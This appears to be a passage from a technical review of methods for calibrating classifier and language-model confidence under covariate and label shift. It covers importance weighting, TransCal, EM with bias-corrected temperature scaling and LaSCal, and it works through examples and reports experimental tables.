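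In the audit, the gap was a weak predictor of harm. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25 for the eight main judges on Qwen's answers, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On Llama's answers it was 0.09, again with an interval that included zero. Using the same labels for the gap and the outcome would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, because an unlucky run of wrong answers in the test set would then both widen the gap and worsen the measured result. Anyone checking this rule on their own data should therefore use separate labels for the gap and the outcome.

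The gap may still be useful. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the association was clearer, and its interval just excluded zero. But the uncorrected judge's Brier score on the 16 separate target labels predicted the error after correction more reliably for both generators. If you have the labels to compute the gap, you can compute that score instead.

### A certificate of failure

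The lower bound also gives a formal test. One replaces the true averages with sample averages and subtracts a margin for sampling error:

L = estimated gap − estimated change in average score − estimated source error − 4εₛ − 2εₜ,

ε = √( ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

Here K is the number of maps under test, δ is the allowed probability of a false statement, and n is the number of labelled cases. The margin uses εₛ for the source sample and εₜ for the target sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every map's target calibration error is at least its L. A map fails if its L exceeds the tolerable error. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

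The weakness is the size of the margin. For six maps and δ = 0.05, 16 labels on each side give ε = 0.44 and a total margin of 2.7, although an accuracy gap can never exceed 1. The certificate rejected nothing in the real audit. Afrin and Shihab then simulated larger samples from populations based on the real records, with a tolerance of 0.10:

| Labels on each side | Total margin | Share of failing maps detected |
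|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Even with 1,024 labels, the certificate rejects a map only when the accuracy gap exceeds the other two terms by 0.43. It never falsely rejected a map, but nearly all the maps in the simulation had errors above the tolerance, so rejecting every map would have been more useful. The same audit found that 16 target labels are better used to fit a new temperature.

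### Estimating calibration error without labels

The simplest estimate of target calibration error is the calibration error on the source, which can be far too low. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE of 1.54 on the source and 16.2 on the target for a digit classifier calibrated on two collections and applied to a third. Estimating target accuracy by average confidence is no better, because the estimated gap between confidence and accuracy is then always zero.

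Better estimators build in an assumption about the shift. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, assume label shift. They first estimate ω, the frequency of a class on the target divided by its frequency on the source, from the model's outputs. For each confidence bin they then compute

estimated share of the class = ω × (share of source cases that are in the bin and in the class) / (share of target cases in the bin),

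and compare this share with the model's confidence. The source labels supply the numerator, and the target needs only unlabelled outputs.

This was tested on real images and reviews, resampled to change the class frequencies. The calibration errors below are based on squared gaps and multiplied by 100.

| Data and model | Source error | True target error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
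| Amazon reviews, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Animal photos, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Animal photos, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

For the reviews, the estimates are much closer to the true value than the source error is. For the photos, they are only slightly closer. But resampling by class produces label shift by design, so the test gives little evidence about how the estimator performs when the label-shift assumption fails. In the mail example, the estimator would give an ECE of 0.25 under covariate shift, when the true value is 0. An estimator that assumes covariate shift would make the opposite mistake under label shift.

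Even when the shift really is label shift, the estimated class frequencies can be wrong. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) works through a two-class case in which a common estimator's error is proportional to both the change in class frequencies and the model's miscalibration on the source data.

Another approach is to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the target data and recalibrate its confidence to match. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that, for two classes, perfect accuracy prediction, perfect estimation of class frequencies and perfect calibration are equivalent problems. The true accuracy among all cases with the same score gives the right confidence for that score, so predicting accuracy is in general no easier than calibrating. Fitting a single temperature, however, requires only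 the overall accuracy.

Garg and colleagues estimate target accuracy with average thresholded confidence. If source accuracy is 80%, they choose the confidence threshold that 80% of source cases exceed. If 65% of target cases exceed the same threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 65%. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods across many image and text datasets. The method assumes that the source threshold still works on the target and that confidence falls when accuracy does. It would probably miss most of the drop in accuracy for the small language models in Shen's tests, whose stated confidence barely varied with accuracy.

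Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026) fit separate parameters for each class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They also combine several confidence scores. On real-world classification tasks, this cut the estimation error by 43% compared with the best earlier methods. The parameters still come from source labels, so this method's estimates would also be wrong if the relationship between confidence and accuracy changed within a class.

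Bahi then set temperatures from estimated accuracy. For graph neural networks, this halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on simulated shifts but was unreliable on five real graphs. A temperature fitted with target labels had worked on those graphs, so the problem was the accuracy estimate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) acknowledges a similar problem with alarms for harmful shift that replace missing labels with a model's estimates of its own errors.

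A second model can reveal an error that one model's outputs cannot. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model assigns an event a probability of 10% in half the cases and 70% in the other half, which implies an overall rate of 40%. A reference model always says 50%, so they can't both be calibrated. If the reference model is calibrated, raising the first model's probabilities to 20% and 80% lowers its Brier score by 0.01, whatever the true rates in the two halves. But the contradiction doesn't show which model is wrong, and if both had implied 50%, there would have been no discrepancy to correct.

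Unmeasured changes can also bias performance estimates. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) estimated GPT-4.1's performance on altered competition mathematics problems from its results on the originals, after adjusting for differences in the text. The estimates were too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed the logic of a problem. Most of the text representations used in the study barely distinguished the altered problems from the originals, so there was little difference to adjust for.

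Lin and colleagues propose reporting a worst-case bound instead of a single estimate. The width of the bound depends partly on how strongly the unmeasured variables affect the outcome and the shift, and the analyst has to assume the strength of these effects. One way to choose plausible values is to hide some measured features and see how much difference they make.

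## Reweighting source data when the inputs change

Under covariate shift, each source label is still valid for inputs like its own, and the only problem is that the source data contain inputs in the wrong proportions. Weighting each labelled source case by its importance weight corrects the proportions. One can then fit a temperature or a Platt map to the weighted cases without target labels.

### Why weighted source loss equals target loss

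Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of a corrected confidence on input x with label y, and write the importance weight as w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x), where t stands for the target and s for the source. Summing over all inputs and labels,

target loss = Σ pₜ(x) · pₜ(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ pₜ(x) · pₛ(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ pₛ(x) · w(x) · pₛ(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

= source average of w(x) · ℓ(x, y).

The second line requires the label probabilities given the input to be the same in the source and the target. The third line divides by pₛ(x), so the source distribution must cover every input that can occur in the target. Under these two conditions, the identity holds for any map and any loss, so the map with the lowest weighted source loss also has the lowest target loss.

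Suppose a model gives confidence 0.9 to both easy and hard inputs, but is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% | 0.84 |
| Share of target | 20% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Importance weight | 0.25 | 4 | |

Among 100 labelled source cases, we would expect 72 correct answers on 80 easy inputs and 12 correct answers on 20 hard ones. The weighted accuracy is

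(0.25 × 72 + 4 × 12) / (0.25 × 80 + 4 × 20) = 66 / 100 = 0.66,

which is the target accuracy. The fitted temperature rises from 1.33 to 3.31, and the corrected confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.66.

The cost is precision, because the 20 hard cases now carry 80% of the weight. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ² = 100² / 325 ≈ 31.

The 100 source labels are about as informative as 31 target labels, so the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 0.09, compared with 0.05 for 100 target labels.

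Weighting matters here because the model gives easy and hard inputs the same confidence. If it gave them 0.9 and 0.6, it would be calibrated on any mixture of the two. *Expectation Consistency Loss* proves that, in general, calibration carries over from source to target exactly when the average chance of a correct answer at each confidence level is the same in both. The inputs can change a great deal without affecting this average. Correcting easy and hard inputs separately would also remove the need for weights, which is why multicalibration can be used instead.

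### Estimating the weights

In practice, nobody knows pₛ(x) or pₜ(x), and estimating either one for images or text is very hard. The standard solution is to estimate only their ratio, by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. This domain classifier needs no task labels. If c(x) is its probability that x came from the target, and ρ is the share of target inputs in its training data, then by Bayes' rule

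w(x) = ((1 − ρ) / ρ) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the first factor is 1. In the example, 80% of the hard inputs in the pooled data come from the target, so c = 0.8 and w = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as required.

The domain classifier must itself be calibrated, and small errors in its probabilities matter most where source data are rare. If it gives a source case a probability c of 0.98 of coming from the target, the case's weight is 49. At 0.99 the weight is 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the influence of a case that may already dominate the fit.

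### Limiting large weights

One remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Another is flattening, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Applied to the 100 cases above, with the result divided by the total weight each time, they give:

| Treatment | Weights (easy, hard) | Estimated target accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1, 1 | 0.84 | 100 |
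| Flattening with power 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | 0.75 | 64 |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.25, 2 | 0.70 | 42 |
| Full weighting | 0.25, 4 | 0.66 | 31 |

Both remedies reduce the estimate's variance but bias it toward the source accuracy. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best compromise depends on the size of the shift, the quality of the estimated weights and the noise in the labels, among other things. None of these are known in advance. The power is often chosen by cross-validation with importance weights, but if the weights are wrong, the choice may be wrong too.

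There is also little theory for weights that are unbounded and have to be estimated. Most work assumes either that the weights are bounded or that they are unbounded but known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). Even two bell curves of equal width with different centres break the first assumption, because their ratio grows without limit in one tail.

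### Three methods from 2020

Three papers applied importance weighting to calibration in 2020, mostly on images. All three estimate weights with a domain classifier, but they differ in the loss they minimise and in how they handle bad weights.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method that later papers call CPCS. It has three steps:

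1. Learn new features of the inputs, chosen so that a domain classifier can hardly separate source from target while the task labels remain predictable.
2. Train a domain classifier on these features, calibrate it with temperature scaling, and convert its outputs into weights.
3. Fit the temperature of the main model by minimising the weighted squared error on held-out source data.

The first step is meant to create the overlap that the identity requires. Overlap matters because larger weights loosen the paper's error bound. If no weight exceeds U, the mean squared error of the weights can be up to (1 + U)⁴ times that of the domain classifier, or 625 times when U is 4.

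They tested the method on three collections of digits (MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which shows house numbers) and on Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera. These are some of the target ECEs, averaged over ten runs:

| Source → target | Raw | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
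| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weights alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST but did worse than plain temperature scaling from MNIST to SVHN. There, most weights were close to zero, so the fit depended on a few source images, and the weights varied greatly between runs. From DSLR to Amazon, the improvement came entirely from the new features, which gave an ECE of 0.214 without weights. Temperature scaling probably failed there because the source was small and easy, with too few mistakes among its 74 validation images to keep the fitted temperature from falling towards zero.

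Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, tested how well weighting works when the weights are exactly right. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, mixed them in different proportions for source and target, and computed the weights from those proportions. When the mix changed from 1:4 in the source to 4:1 in the target, the ECE before recalibration was 0.134. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.124 without weights and 0.030 with them, compared with 0.027 for a temperature fitted on target labels. Weighting therefore achieved 97% of the improvement that target labels gave. Because the experiment changes the class frequencies and weights the classes, it tests label shift more than covariate shift. It still shows that a few hundred or thousand well-weighted source labels can nearly replace target labels.

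Adding enough noise to the true weights made the weighted temperature worse than no correction. With very few validation cases, weighting could also do worse than ordinary temperature scaling.

For more realistic shifts, they estimated the weights with a small neural network. The classifiers came from domain adaptation, which trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together to raise target accuracy. Averaging their results over the 12 transfers between art, clipart, product pictures and photographs in the Office-Home dataset gives:

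| Map | Raw ECE | Without weights | With weights | Fitted on target labels | Recovered share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 | 0.08 |
| Platt scaling | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 | 0.37 |

With estimated weights, the recovered share for temperature scaling falls from 0.97 to 0.08, and five of the 12 transfers end up worse than the raw scores. Weights did improve Platt scaling on 11 transfers and made no difference on the other, perhaps because the multi-class version has more parameters that can fit peculiarities of the source. The paper normalised the weights but didn't clip or flatten them on these data, so the results may understate how much careful weighting can help.

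Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, tried to control the weights automatically. Their method, TransCal, estimates weights by logistic regression on the model's features and minimises a weighted ECE.

TransCal flattens the weights by raising them to a power λ, a meta-parameter between 0 and 1. Clipping the weights was considered but rejected because the right limit differs between tasks. TransCal chooses λ together with the temperature by minimising the estimated target error. This avoids tuning λ by hand, but a λ that gives a low error estimate may not give an accurate one.

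The second is a control variate, a standard way to reduce noise by using a quantity whose true average is known. True importance weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution. If the weights in a particular sample average 1.1, the sample contains too many heavily weighted cases, and if those cases also tend to have large errors, the estimated error is probably too high. TransCal subtracts

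(Cov(weighted error, weight) / Var(weight)) × (average weight − 1).

It then makes a similar adjustment using accuracy on the source, which should equal average confidence there if the model is calibrated on the source. Flattening the weights undermines the first adjustment somewhat, because they no longer average 1. In the worked example, a power of 0.5 brings their average to 0.8.

The variance grows with the mismatch between source and target. Pampari and Ermon, and separately Wang and colleagues, bound it using the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. In the simplest case, the measure they use is the average squared weight over the source. In the worked example this average is 3.25, and 100 / 3.25 again gives an effective sample size of 31.

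In the experiments, TransCal clearly beat temperature scaling and CPCS. These are average ECEs over nine Office-Home transfers and over 12 transfers between Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances:

| Treatment | Office-Home | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.268 | 0.167 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.168 | 0.092 |
| CPCS | 0.198 | not reported |
| TransCal | 0.135 | 0.059 |
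| Temperature fitted on target labels | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| Recovered share, TransCal | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Recovered share, temperature scaling | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Much of the recovery thus comes from ordinary temperature scaling, and weighting adds roughly 0.2 to the share recovered. On Office-Home, removing λ, which reduces bias, raised the ECE only from 0.135 to 0.145. Removing the control variates, which reduce noise, raised it to 0.186, which is worse than temperature scaling without weights.

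### What later comparisons found

Later papers tested these methods mainly as baselines for their own, so their results should be read with some caution. *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared them on classifiers from six domain adaptation methods. The first two rows below are averages over all six, and the last two show individual methods, ATDOC and BNM, on DomainNet, a large set of photographs, paintings, clipart and sketches.

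| Data | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.154 | 0.070 |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 0.162 | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.072 |
| DomainNet, ATDOC | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.235 |
| DomainNet, BNM | 0.243 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.059 |

CPCS did worse than temperature scaling on both averages. TransCal did better, but it was erratic. On DomainNet its recovered share was 0.83 for BNM and −2.1 for ATDOC, even though the images were the same. TransCal tended to help when the raw error was large and do harm when the error was small, which would happen if it often set the temperature too high. This is a serious drawback, because without target labels one can't tell whether the raw error is large or small.

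On digits, weighting helped even less. *Expectation Consistency Loss* trained classifiers on two of the three digit collections and tested them on the third. With MNIST as the target, TransCal lowered the ECE of LeNet-5, a small network, only from 0.273 to 0.269, while calibration with target labels lowered it to 0.003. With SVHN as the target, TransCal raised the ECE from 0.619 to 0.637. The source probably has few images worth weighting, because handwritten digits on a plain background look so unlike photographs of house numbers.

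The same paper uses its theorem to derive an alternative that needs no weights. The method adds a second output layer to the classifier that estimates the probability of each label for every input. It then trains the classifier so that, at each confidence level, these estimates have the same average on source and target. ECE fell to 0.085 on MNIST and 0.215 on SVHN, a recovered share of about 0.7 in both cases. But the method requires retraining the classifier, and because the second layer learns from source labels, it still has to extrapolate on target inputs unlike anything in the source.

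### Testing the assumptions on language models

Weighting can fail because of a change in the label probabilities, a lack of overlap, inaccurate weights or too little data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* audited language models used as judges and tried to separate these causes by building artificial shifts from real judge scores. Each source sample had 200 cases and each target sample had 2,000, with 30 repetitions for each of 12 judges.

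The main control was designed so that weighting had to help. Predictions with scores below the median were correct with probability 0.75, and those with scores above it were correct with probability 0.25. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Platt scaling could not represent this pattern because its slope had to be nonnegative, so at best it could fit the most common scores. Without weights, it fit the high scores, which were rare in the target.

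A second control used a mild shift with a realistic relation between score and correctness. A third kept the inputs the same and reversed the label probabilities. The table shows the average target Brier score, and its last row covers the real transfers between tasks.

| Shift | Platt scaling | With estimated weights | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
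| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Reversed label chances | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real language tasks | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the constructed shift, estimated weights gave the same gain as true weights, so the implementation works. In the mild shift, Platt scaling already fitted the relation well enough, so the weights had nothing to improve. In the third control, reweighting the inputs could not help because the first condition of the identity did not hold.

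Weighting did not help on the real tasks, where Platt scaling had a harm rate of 0.34 with or without it. Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights with a domain classifier, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the questions, and clipped the weights at the 95th percentile. The classifier's median AUROC was 1.0, meaning that it typically ranked every target question as more target-like than every source question. Afrin and Shihab conclude that source and target text do not overlap in this representation. This is plausible, since programming exercises share little wording with yes/no trivia. But each classifier was fitted on only 24 source texts and 16 target texts, then applied to the same texts. With so many possible words, it could separate 40 texts perfectly even if they all came from a single task. An AUROC on held-out texts would be stronger evidence.

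### A healthy effective sample size without overlap

Despite this separation, the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of a possible 24, which looks excellent. The explanation is that the formula measures only how even the weights are. Suppose the domain classifier gives every source question a 1% chance of being from the target. With equal numbers of source and target texts, every weight is then about 0.01, and

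ESS = (24 × 0.01)² / (24 × 0.01²) = 24.

If the weights are all equal, rescaling them to average 1, as the audit did, sets each one to 1, and the weighted fit becomes an ordinary source fit. Clipping evens out the weights further. A low effective sample size therefore indicates that a few cases dominate, but a high one can mean either that source and target are nearly the same or that no source case resembles the target.

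The average weight before rescaling can distinguish the two. Over the source distribution, true weights average to the share of the target that the source covers. This average is 1 when the source covers the whole target and 0 when there is no overlap. An average of 0.01 would suggest that about 1% of target cases have counterparts in the source. Because the estimate comes from the same domain classifier, one should compute it on texts that the classifier did not train on.

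A different representation might restore the overlap, and Park and colleagues attempt this with learned features. However, it can also remove information needed to compute the correct weights. If a representation left out the difference between easy and hard inputs in the worked example, source and target would look identical and every weight would be 1. The overlap would be perfect, but the estimated accuracy would still be 0.84 when the true accuracy is 0.66. The identity's first condition has to hold for the features used to compute the weights, and checking that requires target labels.

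## Correcting for changed class frequencies

Correcting for label shift takes only one importance weight per class, because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. A ten-class problem therefore needs ten weights, whereas covariate shift requires a weight for every possible image or text. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, expect label shift to be easier to handle than covariate shift.

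### The correction from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label on the source and on the target:

pₛ(y | x) = p(x | y) · pₛ(y) / pₛ(x),

pₜ(y | x) = p(x | y) · pₜ(y) / pₜ(x).

The term p(x | y) is the same in both lines, which is the label-shift assumption. Dividing the second line by the first removes it and leaves

pₜ(y | x) = ω(y) · pₛ(y | x) · pₛ(x) / pₜ(x), where ω(y) = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y).

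The factor pₛ(x) / pₜ(x) is the same for every class, so one can drop it and rescale the results to sum to one:

pₜ(y | x) = ω(y) · pₛ(y | x) / Σⱼ ω(j) · pₛ(j | x).

Suppose classes A and B each make up half of the source, but the target is 20% A and 80% B. Then ω(A) = 0.4 and ω(B) = 1.6. If the model gives B a probability of 0.5, the corrected value is

1.6 × 0.5 / (1.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8.

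| Source probability of B | Corrected probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |

The correction changes the predicted class from A to B wherever the source probability of B was between 0.2 and 0.5, so it can improve accuracy as well as calibration. With two classes, it adds ln(1.6 / 0.4) = 1.39 to every logit. This is a Platt map with a slope of 1 and an offset of 1.39, which temperature scaling cannot reproduce because it has no offset.

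### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

The correction needs the target frequencies, which are usually unknown. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate them from the model's outputs on unlabelled target cases. Their procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data, here the labels:

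1. Take the source frequencies as the first guess.
2. Correct every target prediction with Bayes' rule, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target cases. This average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a calibrated classifier only predicts a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for B. On the balanced source, it predicts 0.9 for 90% of the B cases and 10% of the A cases. On the target, where 80% of cases are B, it therefore predicts 0.9 for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of all cases. The successive guesses for the frequency of B are 0.50, 0.69, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.79, and they converge to 0.80. The second guess is the average of the raw predictions, which is too low because those predictions are calibrated for balanced classes.

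Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is also a global one.

The older alternative uses a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier picks each class for cases of each true class. Labelled source data supply these rates, and under label shift they also hold on the target. If q is the target frequency of B, the example gives

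0.74 = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so q = 0.8.

With K classes, there are K such equations to solve. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that this method, black box shift estimation, converges to the true frequencies even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix isn't invertible if the classifier picks B equally often for both, because q then drops out of the equation. A weak classifier also gives noisy estimates. If it picked B for 55% of B cases and 45% of A cases, any sampling error in the observed share of B predictions would be ten times as large in q.

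Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data with a neural network trained on 1,000 balanced cases. Each target had 1,000 cases, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

| True frequency | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Raw accuracy | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
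| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM's estimates were closer to the true frequencies than the other method's whenever the frequencies had changed, although both methods erred towards 50%. The classifier was still nearly as accurate when corrected with EM's estimates as with the true frequencies. Using only 100 target cases made little difference, but training the network on 100 cases instead of 1,000 made its probabilities less accurate and the estimates worse. If the frequencies keep drifting, one has to repeat the estimate, as the section on updating in service discusses.

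### Why the model must be calibrated on the source

The Bayes correction multiplies the model's own probabilities, so any error in them carries over to the target predictions. EM also uses those probabilities to estimate the class frequencies, so miscalibration harms both the frequency estimates and the corrected predictions.

Suppose the model in the example is overconfident. It still gives B a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, but on the source the true chances are 0.7 and 0.3. After the same change to 80% B, the two methods give:

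| | Truth | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target frequency of B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Probability of B where the model gives 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Probability of B where the model gives 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The confusion matrix method gives the right class frequency because it uses measured error rates instead of the model's predicted probabilities. But the corrected probabilities are still wrong, and in the last row both methods assign the wrong class the higher probability. If the model is first recalibrated on source data, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.3, both methods give exactly the right answers.

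*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* proves that EM converges to the true target class frequencies if the whole probability vector is calibrated on the source and the confusion matrix is invertible. Calibrating each class separately is not enough. More target data reduces the sampling error but not the error from miscalibration.

Temperature scaling often fails to provide the calibration that EM needs. Alexandari and colleagues found that, even on fresh data from the source, a temperature-scaled network's average prediction for a class could differ systematically from the frequency of that class. They therefore added an offset bₖ for each class:

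corrected probabilities = softmax(z / T + b).

This map is called bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), and with two classes it is the same as Platt scaling. BCTS fits T and the offsets together by minimising log loss on held-out labelled source data, and EM then runs on the resulting probabilities.

Alexandari and colleagues also changed the source frequencies that EM uses. They use the model's average prediction on held-out source data instead of each class's share of the source labels. Suppose B makes up 50% of the source but the model predicts it with an average probability of 0.6. If EM uses 0.5 as the source frequency, it will infer an increase in B even when nothing has changed, whereas using 0.6 avoids this error. The choice matters most when the calibration map has no offsets, because well-fitted offsets make the two values nearly equal.

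In experiments on images, EM after BCTS outperformed the confusion-matrix methods. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* reports that its mean squared error in the estimated weights was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift, and attributes the gain to information that a confusion matrix discards. A confusion matrix treats predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same, while EM uses the difference. EM lost its advantage when it was given only the information in the confusion matrix.

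*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) introduces LEIP, a newer estimator with a weaker calibration requirement. LEIP first counts the predicted classes among the most confident target cases. It then takes the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each one with the current count and adds its top class to the count. Because LEIP counts only the top class, the probabilities can be somewhat wrong. LEIP beat EM on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a better frequency estimate does not repair the model's probabilities, as the confusion-matrix column above shows, so recalibration would still need the source fit.

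### Recalibrating under label shift

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best recalibration map under label shift is the best map for the source followed by a correction for the shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas follow this order with histogram binning, fitting the bins on labelled source cases and then applying the Bayes correction to the class frequencies in each bin. In a simulation with the same change from 50/50 to 20/80, the corrected bins were almost perfectly calibrated on the target, and estimated weights worked nearly as well as true ones.

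They also prove a bound that requires no assumption about the model. For each bin,

target error ≤ 2κ · (source error) + 2 · (largest error in ω) / (smallest nonzero ω),

where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one, and each bin's error adds up the errors over the classes. In the example κ is 4, so the bound multiplies the source error by eight. With two classes, ten bins and 100 source cases per bin, the paper's 95% limit on the source error is 0.37. The first term alone is then 2.9, although the error can never exceed 2. Even with 10,000 cases per bin, it is 0.29. The bound guarantees that the method works with enough data, but it says little about samples of ordinary size.

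*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) fits a temperature directly to the unlabelled target data, choosing the T that minimises the label-free estimate of calibration error described earlier. The paper compares this with other methods on four datasets, each with equally common classes in the target. The figures are squared calibration errors summed over the classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four models.

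| Data | None | Source temperature | TransCal | BCTS and EM | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam (animal photos) | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal was the best or close to the best method on every dataset, but its large lead on CIFAR-100 should be treated with caution. Its temperatures there were much higher than those of other methods, which Popordanoska and colleagues attribute to the optimisation. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 equally common classes a probability of about 1% on every image. These probabilities are well calibrated for each class, but they are as uninformative as the constant confidence in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment.

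LaSCal also needs a fair amount of data. On images of tissue samples, its error estimates became accurate at about 4,000 cases; with fewer, they were too high. It fits only a temperature, so it doesn't change which class is predicted and cannot turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.8, which the full Bayes correction can do.

### A test on models without a known source

A model that has never trained on a task has no source frequencies for it. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, substitute an implicit prior, the model's average prediction on unlabelled development data. They tested it mainly on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the user supplies. The comparison also covered two open models of the same type, the language models they were built from, and two classifiers trained on the tasks.

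The five datasets covered requests to digital assistants (CLINC150 and HWU64), sentiment in financial news (FPB), hate speech (HateXplain) and question types (TREC-6). For the main test, Iqbal and colleagues drew 50 sets of class frequencies at random around the training frequencies and resampled the test data to match each set.

EM with the implicit prior lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on FPB and 1.8 on HateXplain, the two datasets where its ECE without shift was highest. On the other three, the change was not statistically significant. With five other sets of 50 frequencies, the reduction was 1.7 to 2.5 points on FPB and 1.8 to 2.5 on HateXplain. The effect is therefore real, but the 2.7-point reduction on FPB is probably a slight overestimate.

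Recalibrating with labels from the unshifted development data helped far more than EM alone. On HateXplain, Jev's average ECE under shift was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 after EM alone and 0.071 after BCTS and EM. EM alone achieved only 9% of the reduction that the two achieved together. Most of the error was unrelated to the shift, since Jev's ECE was already 0.279 on unshifted data. Labelled source data can therefore reduce calibration error much more than a good estimate of the new class frequencies.

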